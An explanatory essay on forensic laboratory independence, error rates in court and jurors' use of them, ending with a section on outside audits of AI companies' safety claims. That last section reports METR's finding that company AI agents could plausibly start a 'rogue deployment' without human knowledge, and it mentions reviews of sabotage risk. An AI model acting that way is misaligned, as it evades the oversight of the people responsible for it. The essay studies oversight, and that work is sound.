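Independence may have helped the center start its blind tests, which began 17 months after it left the police. A director who answers to a police chief might find it harder to assign staff to look for errors that defence lawyers could use. But the center also had new managers, a famous scandal to recover from and a board that met in public, and we can't separate their effects from that of independence by looking at one laboratory's history. The center still needed the police to cooperate with the tests.

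### Washington, D.C.

Washington's Department of Forensic Sciences, an agency independent of the police department, took over the police laboratory's work in October 2012. A consultancy had just tested 11 of the fingerprint examiners who were about to transfer, and only two had passed. SNA International's *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report* (2021) found no sign that anyone acted on the result. Many police employees transferred to the new agency without any fresh check of their training or competence.

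Prosecutors brought the failure to light. The *OAG Referral Letter to OIG* (2021), from the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia, reports that an outside examiner working for the federal prosecutors contradicted the laboratory in the case of Rondell McLeod. The question was whether one gun had fired two cartridge cases. SNA's reviewers found that five of the laboratory's examiners had said yes and two had said no. The correct answer was no, because the cartridge cases had different class characteristics.

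Managers reported the comparison as inconclusive. Interviews suggested that some of them saw this as a middle ground, neither right nor wrong. A manager reportedly told one examiner who had found a match to change the answer to inconclusive. The laboratory then gave that answer to its advisory board and its accreditor.

In December 2020 the laboratory's director, Jenifer Smith, told the local radio station WTOP that it was "a darn good lab" with trustworthy results, and pointed out that it was independent, unlike most American crime laboratories (*'You can trust this laboratory'*, 2020). Four months later Sale (2021), writing for the accreditor in *Immediate Suspension of the Department of Forensic Sciences' ANAB Accreditation*, cited credible evidence that the laboratory had "deliberately concealed information". The accreditor withdrew accreditation from all five forensic units in May 2021,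 and casework stopped.

The accreditor's evidence came largely from the prosecutors' audit. SNA found that the laboratory's documents appeared compliant, but the firearms unit had kept faulty records of who had handled evidence, and the same kind of fault recurred every year from 2016 to 2020. In one instance an employee bypassed the quality system and told the accreditor directly.

The city had created a Science Advisory Board of nine volunteers to oversee the laboratory, but this oversight was weak. The Office of the District of Columbia Auditor's *D.C. Forensics Lab Fails to Achieve Independence* (2022) found that the board had no staff and no independent access to the laboratory's records. The laboratory usually set the agenda and led the meetings, which SNA compared to public relations slideshows. When members asked for case files, the laboratory refused, and someone SNA interviewed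 called the board a "Paper Tiger". In April 2020 one member urged the firearms unit to define its criteria for an identification. The unit replied that it followed the theory of the examiners' association AFTE, whose definition PCAST had called circular.

SNA thinks the directors may have mistaken independence for freedom to ignore their customers, mainly the police and prosecutors. The auditor instead blames the prosecutors for bypassing the complaints process, and argues that their separate investigations undermined the laboratory's independence.

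Each is partly right. If a laboratory measures its success by how satisfied prosecutors are, it recreates the pressure that independence was supposed to remove. But a complaint that a result is wrong differs from a complaint that it is slow or unhelpful, and the laboratory had to investigate the first kind whoever made it. The auditor's point about procedure is also hard to accept in full, because the official procedure relied on a director who decided which allegations were credible and a board that couldn't see the files. Had the prosecutors followed it, the error might well have stayed hidden. SNA also disclosed a commercial interest, a contract it had won to upgrade the laboratory's case-management software.

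SNA's recommendation that the advisory board be made up of experienced laboratory practitioners is somewhat questionable. SNA argued that researchers don't know the details of forensic operations. Practitioners would probably have spotted the poor record-keeping sooner. But the history of hair and bite-mark comparison shows that a whole profession can share an error, so a board needs some members from outside it.

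The city has rebuilt part of the laboratory. The D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *FY 2025 Performance Accountability Report* (2026) dates the reaccreditation of its DNA and chemistry units to December 2023 and of its fingerprint unit to January 2025. The report describes the fingerprint unit's reaccreditation as fully restoring all the testing the laboratory offers, but states elsewhere that staffing cannot support every request. The laboratory no longer has a firearms unit. It plans to finish rebuilding one by the end of 2028 and had completed one of nine milestones. In February 2026 the department still had an interim director.

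Reform of the laboratory's governance has been slower. D.C. Council's *Restoring Trust and Credibility to Forensic Sciences Amendment Act of 2022* (2022) would make the laboratory an independent agency within the city government, give the board access to all its records and publish more of its documents. But in Washington, provisions that cost money take effect only when a budget funds them. D.C. Council's *Science Advisory Board*, the section of the city's code that governs the board, has the words "Not Funded" in place of new provisions. Counsel Stack's *Annual budget for the Forensic Sciences and Public Health Laboratory*, from a 2026 copy of the code, has the same words in place of the laboratory's own budget process.

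Meanwhile, the board seems to work much as before. At its November 2024 meeting, five members spent less than an hour and a half hearing officials give overviews of each division, according to the D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *Science Advisory Board Meeting Minutes* (2024). The minutes record no review of a complaint or a case.

### A market in England and Wales

England and Wales tried to keep laboratories separate from the police by buying forensic work from companies. The government-owned Forensic Science Service closed in March 2012, after ministers said it was losing about £2 million a month. Private laboratories and the police forces' own units took over its work.

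A private laboratory doesn't take orders from a chief constable, but it may lose its contracts if the police find it slow, expensive or awkward. The police can also do the work themselves, so after 2012 they were both the main customers of private laboratories and their competitors. Each task that a force moved in-house went back under police control.

Competition also helped by giving investigators another laboratory to turn to. After the murder of ten-year-old Damilola Taylor in 2000, the Forensic Science Service, a state laboratory independent of the police, missed blood on a suspect's shoe. Scientists at a private competitor found it years later, and a jury convicted two brothers of manslaughter in 2006.

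Private laboratories failed too. In 2017 police chiefs disclosed that staff at Randox Testing Services, a toxicology company in Manchester, were suspected of manipulating quality-control data, and that more than 10,000 cases might be affected. The alleged misconduct resembled that of the DNA analyst in Colorado, who worked in a government laboratory.

A Forensic Science Regulator had existed since 2007 but could not enforce its standards. In 2019 a House of Lords committee described a service weakened by cuts and poor leadership, and called for the regulator to have legal powers. Parliament granted these powers in 2021. The regulator can now investigate work that poses a substantial risk to the course of justice and can order a provider to stop. Its code of practice took effect in October 2023, and courts may take a breach of the code into account.

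These powers apply to both police units and companies, but they haven't settled the argument about ownership. In 2025 a commission set up by a parliamentary group on miscarriages of justice warned that the sector was still deteriorating, and that the growing share of work done inside police forces threatened its impartiality. Nobody measured error rates before and after the Forensic Science Service closed, so neither its defenders nor supporters of a market can show how the change affected accuracy.

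### Queensland

The state DNA laboratory in Queensland, Australia, belonged to the health department. Its governance was independent of the police and it was accredited, but it gave police and courts misleading results for more than four years.

In early 2018 the laboratory stopped fully processing samples that contained only a small measured amount of DNA, although concentrating such a sample could sometimes have produced a usable profile. It reported instead that there was not enough DNA for further processing, which a detective or lawyer would naturally take to mean that nothing more could be done. Managers had told the police that the change would save effort with little downside, and the police had agreed to it.

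The doubts came from outside the laboratory. Police officers asked for more work on some samples, and it succeeded more often than they had expected. Kirsty Wright, a forensic biologist, criticised the laboratory in a newspaper's podcast about the unsolved 2013 murder of Shandee Blackburn. The state then appointed Walter Sofronoff, a former senior judge, to lead a commission of inquiry. In December 2022 the commission made 123 recommendations and reported that the laboratory had issued untrue statements.

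Police control did not cause this failure. Managers wanted to get through cases faster, a pressure any busy laboratory faces, and their customers could not tell whether an "insufficient" result was correct or premature. The error mostly hid evidence, which could protect the guilty or deprive an innocent suspect of a profile pointing to someone else.

Queensland then set up Forensic Science Queensland, and a 2023 law fixed the roles of its director and advisory council. The service moved into the Attorney-General's portfolio, which also includes the state's prosecutors, so by a strict test of governance it became less independent. A second inquiry in 2023, led by the former judge Annabelle Bennett, examined an automated method of extracting DNA that the laboratory had adopted in 2007. The method recovered far less DNA than the manual one it replaced, and the laboratory's own trial of it had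 been badly flawed. The first inquiry had the power to compel evidence but had not fully resolved this older problem.

### Who can look inside?

Texas has kept many of its laboratories inside police agencies but put an outside body over all of them. The Texas Forensic Science Commission, which state legislators created in 2005, must investigate alleged negligence or misconduct that would substantially affect a forensic result. It also licenses analysts and oversees laboratories' accreditation. By law its members include people nominated by the prosecutors' and defence lawyers' associations.

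Laboratories have to disclose their own serious failures to the Texas Forensic Science Commission. According to its *Fourteenth Annual Report*, the commission had received 416 disclosures and 409 complaints from others by 30 November 2025, and had dealt with all but 26 of the 825. It publishes a database of the outcomes. A rise in these figures could mean either more mistakes or more honesty about them, so they aren't error rates.

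An investigation from the latest year shows what a duty to disclose can achieve. The state police laboratory in Weslaco reported that a drug analyst had deliberately altered a form to avoid either a recorded quality incident or extra work. Something similar happened in Colorado in 2018, but managers there kept the matter inside the laboratory. Although the Weslaco laboratory belongs to a police agency, the case reached an outside investigator and led to a public report. Managers can still break a duty to disclose, but keeping quiet would then be a second offence, not just a misjudgment.

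A laboratory's disclosure may also give only the laboratory's account. When a private DNA laboratory reported a former analyst for misconduct, the analyst answered each allegation and raised concerns about the laboratory's own quality system. An internal inquiry might not have looked beyond the laboratory's account.

The commission must dismiss complaints about the part of an autopsy that a pathologist performs, and it reviews unaccredited disciplines only when it thinks doing so would be a good use of public money. In a report on the Tarrant County medical examiner's laboratory, the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2012) stated that none of its findings was a comment on anyone's guilt or innocence. Even if the commission agrees with a prisoner about the science, the prisoner therefore still has to persuade a court.

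Politicians can also weaken the Texas Forensic Science Commission. In 2009, it was due to hear from a fire scientist who had criticised the arson evidence against Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas had executed. Two days before the hearing, Governor Rick Perry replaced the commission's chairman and two other members, and the new chairman cancelled the hearing. In November 2025, five of the nine members were still serving after their terms had expired, which makes them easy to replace.

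The commission has recently begun to address measurement as well as misconduct. Its investigation of the Nanon Williams case led to a working group on firearms, which has approved blind verification policies for all the state's firearms laboratories. The group is also preparing tables to help lawyers understand how reliability varies with the quality of the evidence.

The National Commission on Forensic Science was in a weaker position than the Texas commission. The Justice Department and NIST set it up in 2013 to advise the attorney general. Its scientists, judges, lawyers and laboratory directors produced useful criticism, including the document on how easy proficiency tests were. But it could not investigate a laboratory or order anyone to disclose anything. It also depended on the department it advised, which runs the FBI laboratory and prosecutes federal crimes. In April 2017 Attorney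 General Jeff Sessions declined to renew its charter, and it ended that month. To end the Texas commission, legislators would have had to repeal a law.

### What independence did alone

The table sets out who controlled each laboratory and how a failure came to light.

| Laboratory | Who ran it | Who paid | Outside access to its records | Who exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, before 2014 | Police | City | Little until the scandal | Journalists and outside auditors |
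| Washington, 2012–2021 | Separate city agency | City | Advisory board, without its own access | Prosecutors' outside examiner |
| Randox, Manchester | Private company | Mostly police forces | Accreditor, and a regulator without legal powers | The company, which told the police |
| Queensland, to 2022 | Health department | State | Accreditor | Police, an outside scientist and journalists |
| Weslaco, Texas | State police | State | State commission | The laboratory, under a duty to disclose |

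These cases can show that a laboratory outside the police may fail badly, but not whether such laboratories fail more or less often than police ones. No one assigned laboratories to different kinds of governance at random, and most of the cases are well known because something went wrong. The comparison also makes open laboratories look worse, since a laboratory that outsiders can inspect will have more of its failures discovered.

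Even so, the cases show that independence from the police is not enough to make a laboratory trustworthy. In Washington, separating the laboratory from the police removed one source of pressure, but it did not correct the examiners' weak skills, and managers hid a mistake for reasons of their own. In Queensland the pressure came from the workload. Both laboratories were independent while they were issuing wrong or misleading results, so their independence alone did not give outsiders enough reason to trust them.

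The Houston center's independence became useful to the public when the center combined it with hidden tests and a board that discusses problems in public. Independence probably made both easier to start and harder for a police chief to stop. But outsiders got evidence about accuracy from the tests, and the open meetings let them learn of a backlog or a dismissal.

The Weslaco case suggests that outside access can provide some of the benefits of independence without a change of ownership, and much more cheaply. The Texas commission had about $716,000 for 2025, including licence fees, to oversee the whole state. Washington built a new agency and must now spend years restoring it, and the provisions that would give the agency's own board access to its records are still unfunded.

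## What do courts, jurors and the public do with an admitted error rate?

Black-box studies and hidden tests have given outsiders error rates that nobody had thirty years ago. Trust becomes better founded only if the people who rely on laboratories use these figures. Judges usually see them first, because they decide whether a jury hears the evidence.

### What Rule 702 asks of a judge

The *Daubert* decision gave federal judges five questions to ask about an expert's method: whether it has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed published work on it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the scientific community accepts it (Koehler, 2018, *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*). A 2000 amendment to Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence made the decision's central idea a requirement, so that an expert must have sufficient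 facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case.

An amendment in December 2023 made the rule stricter, as Garrett, Scurich and colleagues (2023) explain in *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments*. The side offering an expert must now show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements, and the opinion must reflect a reliable use of the method. "More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, so a method doesn't qualify just by being right 51% of the time.

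The drafters were responding to judges who admitted doubtful testimony and let jurors decide how much weight it deserved. Some federal courts may still do this. According to a petition to the US Supreme Court in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide*, two federal appeals courts leave every challenge to an expert's factual basis to the jury, while five others require the judge to rule first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had urged the Court to hear the case, reports in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp* (2026) that the Court declined it in May 2026.

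Judges have paid more attention to firearms evidence. More than half of the rulings in Garrett and colleagues' database, described in the same article, date from after 2010. Stuckey (2025) thinks courts began to reconsider the technique's validity only in the last few years. Canadian courts have admitted firearms evidence for nearly a century, largely on the examiners' own claims, according to law professor Sara Gordon's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026).

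### The Abruquah decision

In August 2012, police in Maryland found Ivan Aguirre-Herrera shot dead in the house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. They recovered bullets from the scene and a Taurus revolver that Abruquah said was his. The trial judge barred the firearms examiner, Scott McVeigh, from claiming any certainty. McVeigh then told the jury that the revolver had fired four of the bullets and a fragment, without using the word "certainty". The jury convicted Abruquah of murder.

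In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland reversed Abruquah's conviction by four votes to three. It held that an examiner may say whether the marks on a bullet are consistent with those from the defendant's gun, but that the evidence before the trial judge did not support an unqualified statement that the gun fired the bullet.

The majority called the low false positive rate in the studies by far the most persuasive evidence for the examiners, but doubted that it applied to real cases. The people in the studies knew that researchers were testing them and that an inconclusive answer would not count as a mistake. Their answers were also inconsistent. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners who saw a set of bullets again put it in the same category 79% of the time when one gun had fired them all and 65% of the time when two had. A different examiner chose the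 same category as the first for only 31% of the different-gun sets. Yet an experienced examiner testifying for the state could not recall a verifier ever disagreeing with a colleague in his decades of work. Those verifiers knew the first conclusion, which probably explains much of the difference.

The study also hadn't tested Taurus revolvers, the type of gun in this case. Examiners identified 89.7% of same-gun bullets when the gun was a Beretta pistol but only 56.6% when it was a Ruger, and the trial record contained little to show how well they would do with a Taurus.

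The majority's argument about inconclusive answers is weaker. The judges observed that the false positive rate for bullets would rise from 0.7% to 10.13% if the first grade of inconclusive, the one closest to an identification, counted as a wrong match. That would add 268 answers to the 20 false identifications, but an examiner who gave one of those answers would not tell a jury that the bullets matched. Justice Steven Gould similarly argued, in a dissent quoted in The Baltimore Sun's *Md. Supreme Court imposes limits on ballistics evidence used to link guns* (2023), that the court needed to know how reliable an identification is when an examiner makes one. In the study, 20 of 1,096 identifications (1.8%) were wrong, but that rate depends on the mix of pairs tested, about a third of which came from the same gun.

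The trial judge had weighed ten factors and found that eight favoured the state, and Justice Michele Hotten argued in dissent that an appeals court should rarely overturn such a judgment. In her view, trial judges need only find that a method passes a threshold of reliability, and the jury can then decide how much weight to give the evidence.

Houston's mock cases, published in 2022, were directly relevant to how examiners behave in casework. The state cited them on appeal, but the majority refused to consider them because the trial judge had never seen them. A court's knowledge of an error rate therefore depends on what the lawyers file and when they file it.

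### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

In *State v. Adams* (May 2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals went further than Maryland. Two examiners had matched cartridge cases from a shooting outside a nightclub to a Taurus handgun from Odell Adams's home. The court ruled that the state had not shown that the examiners' method was scientifically valid, and reversed the convictions.

The court's main reason concerned the standard for a match. Examiners ask whether the marks agree more closely than the closest agreement they have ever seen between items from different guns. This "best known non-match" exists only in each examiner's memory, so two examiners who disagree cannot find out why. The court accepted that examiners often get the right answer, but it objected to presenting a personal judgment to jurors as science. It left open whether experts may testify from practical experience if jurors will recognise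 it as such.

The judges treated the error rate as neutral. They accepted that the average rate of false positives looked low, but thought an average was little help to a juror who could not tell how the testifying examiner compared with it. That examiner had made no errors on her competency tests or in one closed-set study, but she kept no data on her past comparisons. The court's concern was reasonable, because a few examiners made nearly half the errors in the FBI/Ames study. A record of hidden tests would have partly addressed that concern.

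The court also misread the error rate. It adopted much of the reasoning of a federal judge who had excluded a match to the same gun in 2020, including his inference that a false positive rate of 2.2% could mean a wrongful conviction in one of every 46 cases. But the 2.2% applies only to comparisons with the wrong gun, and most defendants' guns may be the right one. Suppose examiners declare a match for 75% of guns that fired the bullet and 2.2% of guns that did not. If police submit 1,000 guns and 900 are the right one, examiners will make 675 correct identifications and about two false ones, so roughly one identification in 300 is wrong. If only 500 are right, it is one in 35. The share of identifications that are wrong therefore depends on how often police submit the right gun as well as on the examiners' accuracy.

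The Oregon Supreme Court agreed in 2025 to review *Adams*, as the Oregon Court of Appeals noted when it applied the decision to another defendant.

In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court then turned to fingerprints in *State v. French G. Lee* (2026). A jury had convicted Lee of burgling the same restaurant on two occasions, and only fingerprints linked him to the crimes. The trial judge had admitted them without a hearing, relying on a century of practice and on rulings by federal courts. The justices unanimously ordered a hearing before a special adjudicator, who will also consider whether jurors need new instructions. They expressed no view on the outcome and left the conviction in place for now. They added that it was "far from ideal" for the defence to attack such established evidence without bringing any witnesses.

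New Jersey prosecutors argued in the *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026) that a costly hearing would only "re-establish what is already known." They have a point, since PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid. But PCAST also thought the error rate was likely to be higher than many jurors expected, and a hearing could decide what to tell jurors about it.

Both sides tend to quote whichever error rates help them, so a judge who hears only one figure learns little from it. The defence lawyer in New Jersey told the judge that studies had found fingerprint error rates of one in 306 and one in 18. Those are PCAST's upper bounds, and the observed rates were about one in 600 and one in 24. In *US v. James* (2024), in the District Court of the Virgin Islands, federal prosecutors defended firearms comparison by citing studies whose error rates were mostly 0% and at most 1.6%.

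Other judges have followed precedent. In a firearms case after 2023, a trial judge held that earlier decisions obliged the court to treat the technique as reliable, according to an order on the New Jersey Courts website. A Colorado trial court allowed an examiner to testify without limits, and the ACLU of Colorado (2026) joined a brief asking a higher court to reject that ruling. Connecticut's Supreme Court, by contrast, ordered a new murder trial because the trial judge had refused to hear a challenge to gunshot residue evidence, according to Law360's *Conn. Justices Order New Trial Over Gun Residue Science*.

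### Does cautious wording work?

Many judges let examiners testify but restrict what they may say. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a judge in Washington, D.C., who let an examiner say only that the defendant's pistol could not be excluded. One of the paper's authors had served as an expert in that case. In *US v. Graham* (2024), a federal district judge admitted an identification but, citing the amended Rule 702, limited the examiner to the Justice Department's approved language. That language forbids claims of absolute certainty or a zero error rate but still allows an examiner to report an identification.

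Maryland appeals judges have enforced the new limits. The Appellate Court of Maryland reversed a man's convictions over the shooting of three people because an examiner had gone beyond what *Abruquah* allows, even though the trial came before that decision. In August 2025 a Maryland appeals court approved testimony that an unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025). The examiners' association AFTE complains that *Abruquah*'s guidance on "unqualified testimony" is vague.

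These appeals show what happens when a defence lawyer objects, but not how often examiners exceed a limit and nobody objects. The FBI's hair examiners overstated their findings far more often at trial than in their written reports, so a careful laboratory report doesn't guarantee careful testimony.

Limits on how examiners describe a match may not affect the verdict, even when examiners follow them. In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) tested several ways of wording a match. Only the most cautious wording, that the examiner "cannot exclude the defendant's gun," significantly reduced guilty verdicts and jurors' estimates of the likelihood of guilt. Cross-examination did not change this. If real jurors behave the same way, the judge in Abruquah's trial achieved little by forbidding the word "certainty."

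However, "cannot exclude," the phrase that does sway jurors, conveys little of the evidence's strength. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners did not eliminate the gun in 97% of same-gun bullet comparisons and 66% of different-gun ones. If "cannot exclude" means only that the examiner did not eliminate the gun, its likelihood ratio is about 1.5, compared with about 109 for an identification in the same study. A judge who makes an examiner say "cannot exclude" instead of "identified" may be protecting the defendant from an exaggeration by having the examiner understate the evidence.

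The word "identification" has the opposite problem. Aggadi and colleagues cite a finding that 71% of laypeople think a fingerprint identification excludes everyone else in the world. Even a ratio of 10,000 would not do that. In their example, each of 100,000 guns is equally likely to have fired a bullet. After a match with a ratio of 10,000, the odds that the matching gun fired it are still only about one to ten. With only four possible guns, the same match would leave almost no doubt. An examiner who says "identification" has in effect assumed how many other guns were possible, which is for the jury to decide.

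Jurors could instead hear how often examiners in tests report a match when the gun is the right one and how often they report a match when it is not. This would avoid both mistakes if jurors can use the numbers.

### What jurors do with numbers

In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 897 people recruited online testimony about either fingerprints or an unfamiliar technique for comparing voices. Some versions included an error rate or a likelihood ratio. Stating an error rate reduced guilty votes more for fingerprints than for voice comparison, which participants already doubted. This is sensible because someone who thinks a method is almost perfect has more to learn from its error rate than someone who already expects mistakes.

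Blind tests can give jurors a record of how the examiner in their case has performed. *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020) examined how jurors would use that record. Participants read a transcript of a mock trial in which the central evidence was either a bite mark on a victim's arm or a fingerprint on a robber's gun. In one version, the examiner had made no mistakes on blind tests in the past year, and in another, the examiner had made six. In a third, the examiner claimed to be highly proficient but offered no proof, and in a fourth, proficiency did not come up.

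The first experiment had 1,398 participants, chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender, income, race and region. They convicted less often when the examiner had made six mistakes than when the examiner said nothing about proficiency, but a perfect record did not increase convictions. In the second experiment, with 1,420 participants, a defence lawyer cross-examined some of the examiners. This time a perfect record increased convictions and helped the examiner withstand questioning. Crozier and colleagues found that cross-examination significantly reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a poor record.

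This result differs from the firearms experiment, in which cross-examination had no effect. One possible reason is that the lawyer in this experiment could point to a list of six mistakes, which gave jurors a reason to doubt one witness. If jurors hear only a general warning that examiners can be wrong, they have to doubt a whole profession.

Jurors still convicted 65% of the time in the first experiment and 71% in the second when the examiner had made six mistakes. Crozier and colleagues take this as reassurance for laboratories that fear disclosure, though a defendant might find it alarming. Whether the jurors gave the mistakes too little weight depends on the rest of the evidence and on how many tests the examiner had taken, since six mistakes would be damning in ten tests but might be better than average in 600.

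Jurors seem less able to tell which mistakes matter. In an experiment with a nationally representative sample of American adults, a fingerprint examiner's score on a proficiency test affected how much weight people gave the examiner's opinion, but the type of mistake did not, even though false positives weaken a reported match much more than missed matches do. An examiner who identifies 75% of same-source prints and wrongly matches 0.5% of different-source prints has a likelihood ratio of 150. If the examiner wrongly matched another 5% of different-source prints, the ratio would fall to about 14. If the examiner instead missed another 5% of same-source prints, it would fall only to 140.

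Voluntary disclosure also rewards the wrong people. In both of Crozier and colleagues' experiments, an examiner who claimed without proof to be proficient won more convictions than one with six recorded mistakes. An examiner with a poor record would therefore do better to claim proficiency than to disclose the record. Laboratories would gain in the same way by releasing only good scores, so Crozier and colleagues want them to release all their scores and defence lawyers to have access to them.

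Jurors respond to some good reasons for doubt besides test scores. *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science* (2019) reports an experiment in which a bite-mark expert admitted under questioning to relying on subjective judgment, or to having seen irrelevant case information that might have biased the opinion. Each admission made the expert less credible and reduced convictions. The researchers suggest that examiners can protect themselves by working without such information. This would improve fingerprint analysis as well as make it more persuasive, but it could also give jurors more confidence in bite-mark analysis, whose premises have no good support.

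In other respects, jurors rely on weak signals. In one experiment, an expert who smiled and spoke deferentially seemed more credible than the same expert giving the same testimony coldly. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence* reports a trial simulation in which questions informed by science did not help 192 mock jurors judge the quality of an intelligence test. In a companion experiment, the test's scientific quality affected neither judges' rulings on admissibility nor their ratings of that quality. Lawyers noticed when the test was unreliable, but not when the psychologist giving it already expected a particular result. An intelligence test is very different from a bullet comparison, but these results are a reason not to assume that judges will spot a bad study that jurors would miss.

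In all these experiments, people read or watched a short invented trial and then gave an opinion, usually alone. Real jurors deliberate together and know that someone may go to prison.

### What the public believes

Jurors come to court with beliefs about forensic science, and some of those beliefs are false. Koehler put three false statements to a random sample of 322 Americans eligible for jury service. More than four in five believed each one, and 64% believed all three. The first was that a century of tests had shown everyone's fingerprints to be unique. The second was that studies put the chance of a competent examiner matching DNA from two different people at less than one in a million. The third was that scientific tests provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that American courts admit.

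Koehler also cites a study that asked people how likely examiners in five forensic fields were to make a mistake. The median estimates ranged from one in 100,000 for document examination to one in ten million for DNA analysis. On announced DNA tests, analysts have made about one false positive for every 6,000 possible responses, more than 1,600 times the public's estimate. The error rate in casework might be higher or lower, but it would have to be far lower for the public's estimate to be right. A laboratory that published accurate error rates would therefore lower most people's confidence, even if its work was excellent.

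Evidence from outside forensic science suggests that admitting uncertainty does little harm to public trust, though laboratories may fear that it would destroy that trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers.

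That is encouraging for a laboratory deciding whether to publish a range. But admitting that a witness sometimes incriminates the wrong person is different from giving an uncertain estimate of immigration, and mock jurors who heard about an examiner's mistakes did convict less often. A small fall in trust is also good news only if the uncertainty justified no more than that. If people hardly adjust their confidence when a figure is very uncertain, they could still trust a source far too much after it had been open about its weaknesses.

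To find out whether reforming a laboratory changes public trust, researchers would need to survey the same community before and after the reform. In Colorado, the consultants interviewed outsiders only after the scandal, so their evidence can't show whether trust changed. Houston's published figures cover test results and backlogs, not residents' opinions of the laboratory.

Even a careful survey would be easy to misread. Suppose 50% of a city's residents trust its laboratory, and the figure rises to 70% after the city gives the laboratory a new name and building. If examiners make as many mistakes as before, the reform has failed, and the extra confidence is manufactured trust. Now suppose another laboratory cuts its false positive rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 and publishes both figures. Residents who had assumed a rate of one in a million will trust it less than they did, although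 they have good evidence that its rate is now ten times lower.

A more informative survey would ask people to estimate the error rates of two laboratories, one good and one poor, before and after seeing the laboratories' hidden-test results. If disclosure works, the estimates should move towards the measured rates, and people should trust the better laboratory more. Average trust could rise, fall or stay the same.

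## Who checks AI companies' safety claims, and on whose terms?

A defendant who doubts a fingerprint match can ask a judge for a hearing, but someone who doubts an AI company's safety rating usually has nobody to ask, because the company owns the models and the records behind the rating. Outsiders generally see that evidence only when the company agrees to show it, on terms it helped write.

### Company reports, private evaluators and government institutes

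Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of the most advanced AI systems as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any paying customer. A few had earlier or deeper access, under confidential contracts that let the company influence the scope, timing and publication of the work. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting the evaluators back.

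Evaluators have gained more access since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The table shows who controls what in each kind of check.

| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | What the checkers see | Who controls publication |
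|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company system cards and risk reports | The company | The company | Everything the company has | The company |
| Most private evaluators | Varies, sometimes the company | The evaluator, within any contract | Usually what customers see | The evaluator, but the company has influence if it shared secrets |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | METR, though Anthropic dropped one planned check | Internal data and staff interviews | METR, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
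| Government institutes in the UK and US | Taxpayers | The institute | What the company agrees to, sometimes including internal documents | The institute, under terms that are rarely public |

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. AI companies don't pay the institutes' staff, but the institutes still need the companies' cooperation to access an unreleased model.

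METR has been unusually frank about its own terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared its most capable internal model and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", with agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

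None of the four companies that finished the pilot had the right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But any participant could have left silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether other companies started the pilot and withdrew. Participants could also redact non-public details, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

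METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Careful authors drop weak claims anyway, but if METR drops them more readily when they would embarrass a company, the lack of criticism in its report is weaker evidence of good conduct than it seems.

### Four levels of assurance

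Brundage and colleagues want readers to know how much an audit can support, so they propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about one system. Over a few weeks or months, auditors test several versions of it, read some internal documents and interview key staff, but they take much of what the company tells them as given. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first examples. METR thought its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

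AAL-2 gives moderate assurance and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. It takes months at least. Auditors see training logs, records of how the company divides its computing power, and unredacted safety arguments. They rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and they check that the model they are testing is the one the public uses. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues expected audits at this level to be possible by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

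At AAL-3, auditors would stay for years, have full access to the inside of every model, and be free to examine anything that worried them. AAL-4 would add continuous verification designed to catch a company actively deceiving its auditors, and rigorous enough to support a treaty between states.

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. AAL-3 would need, for example, computing records with cryptographic proof of their origin, so that a company couldn't quietly edit them. To rule out deception, an auditor would also have to know that the company had no unlisted models and that its records accounted for all its chips. The company now supplies most of the evidence on both points. Brundage and colleagues propose a research programme to make both levels workable and affordable.

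Colorado's DNA laboratory shows why the upper levels matter. Auditors there read spreadsheets that a dishonest analyst had already edited. Auditors working at AAL-1 and AAL-2 could find honest mistakes but, like those in Colorado, would be less likely to find fraud.

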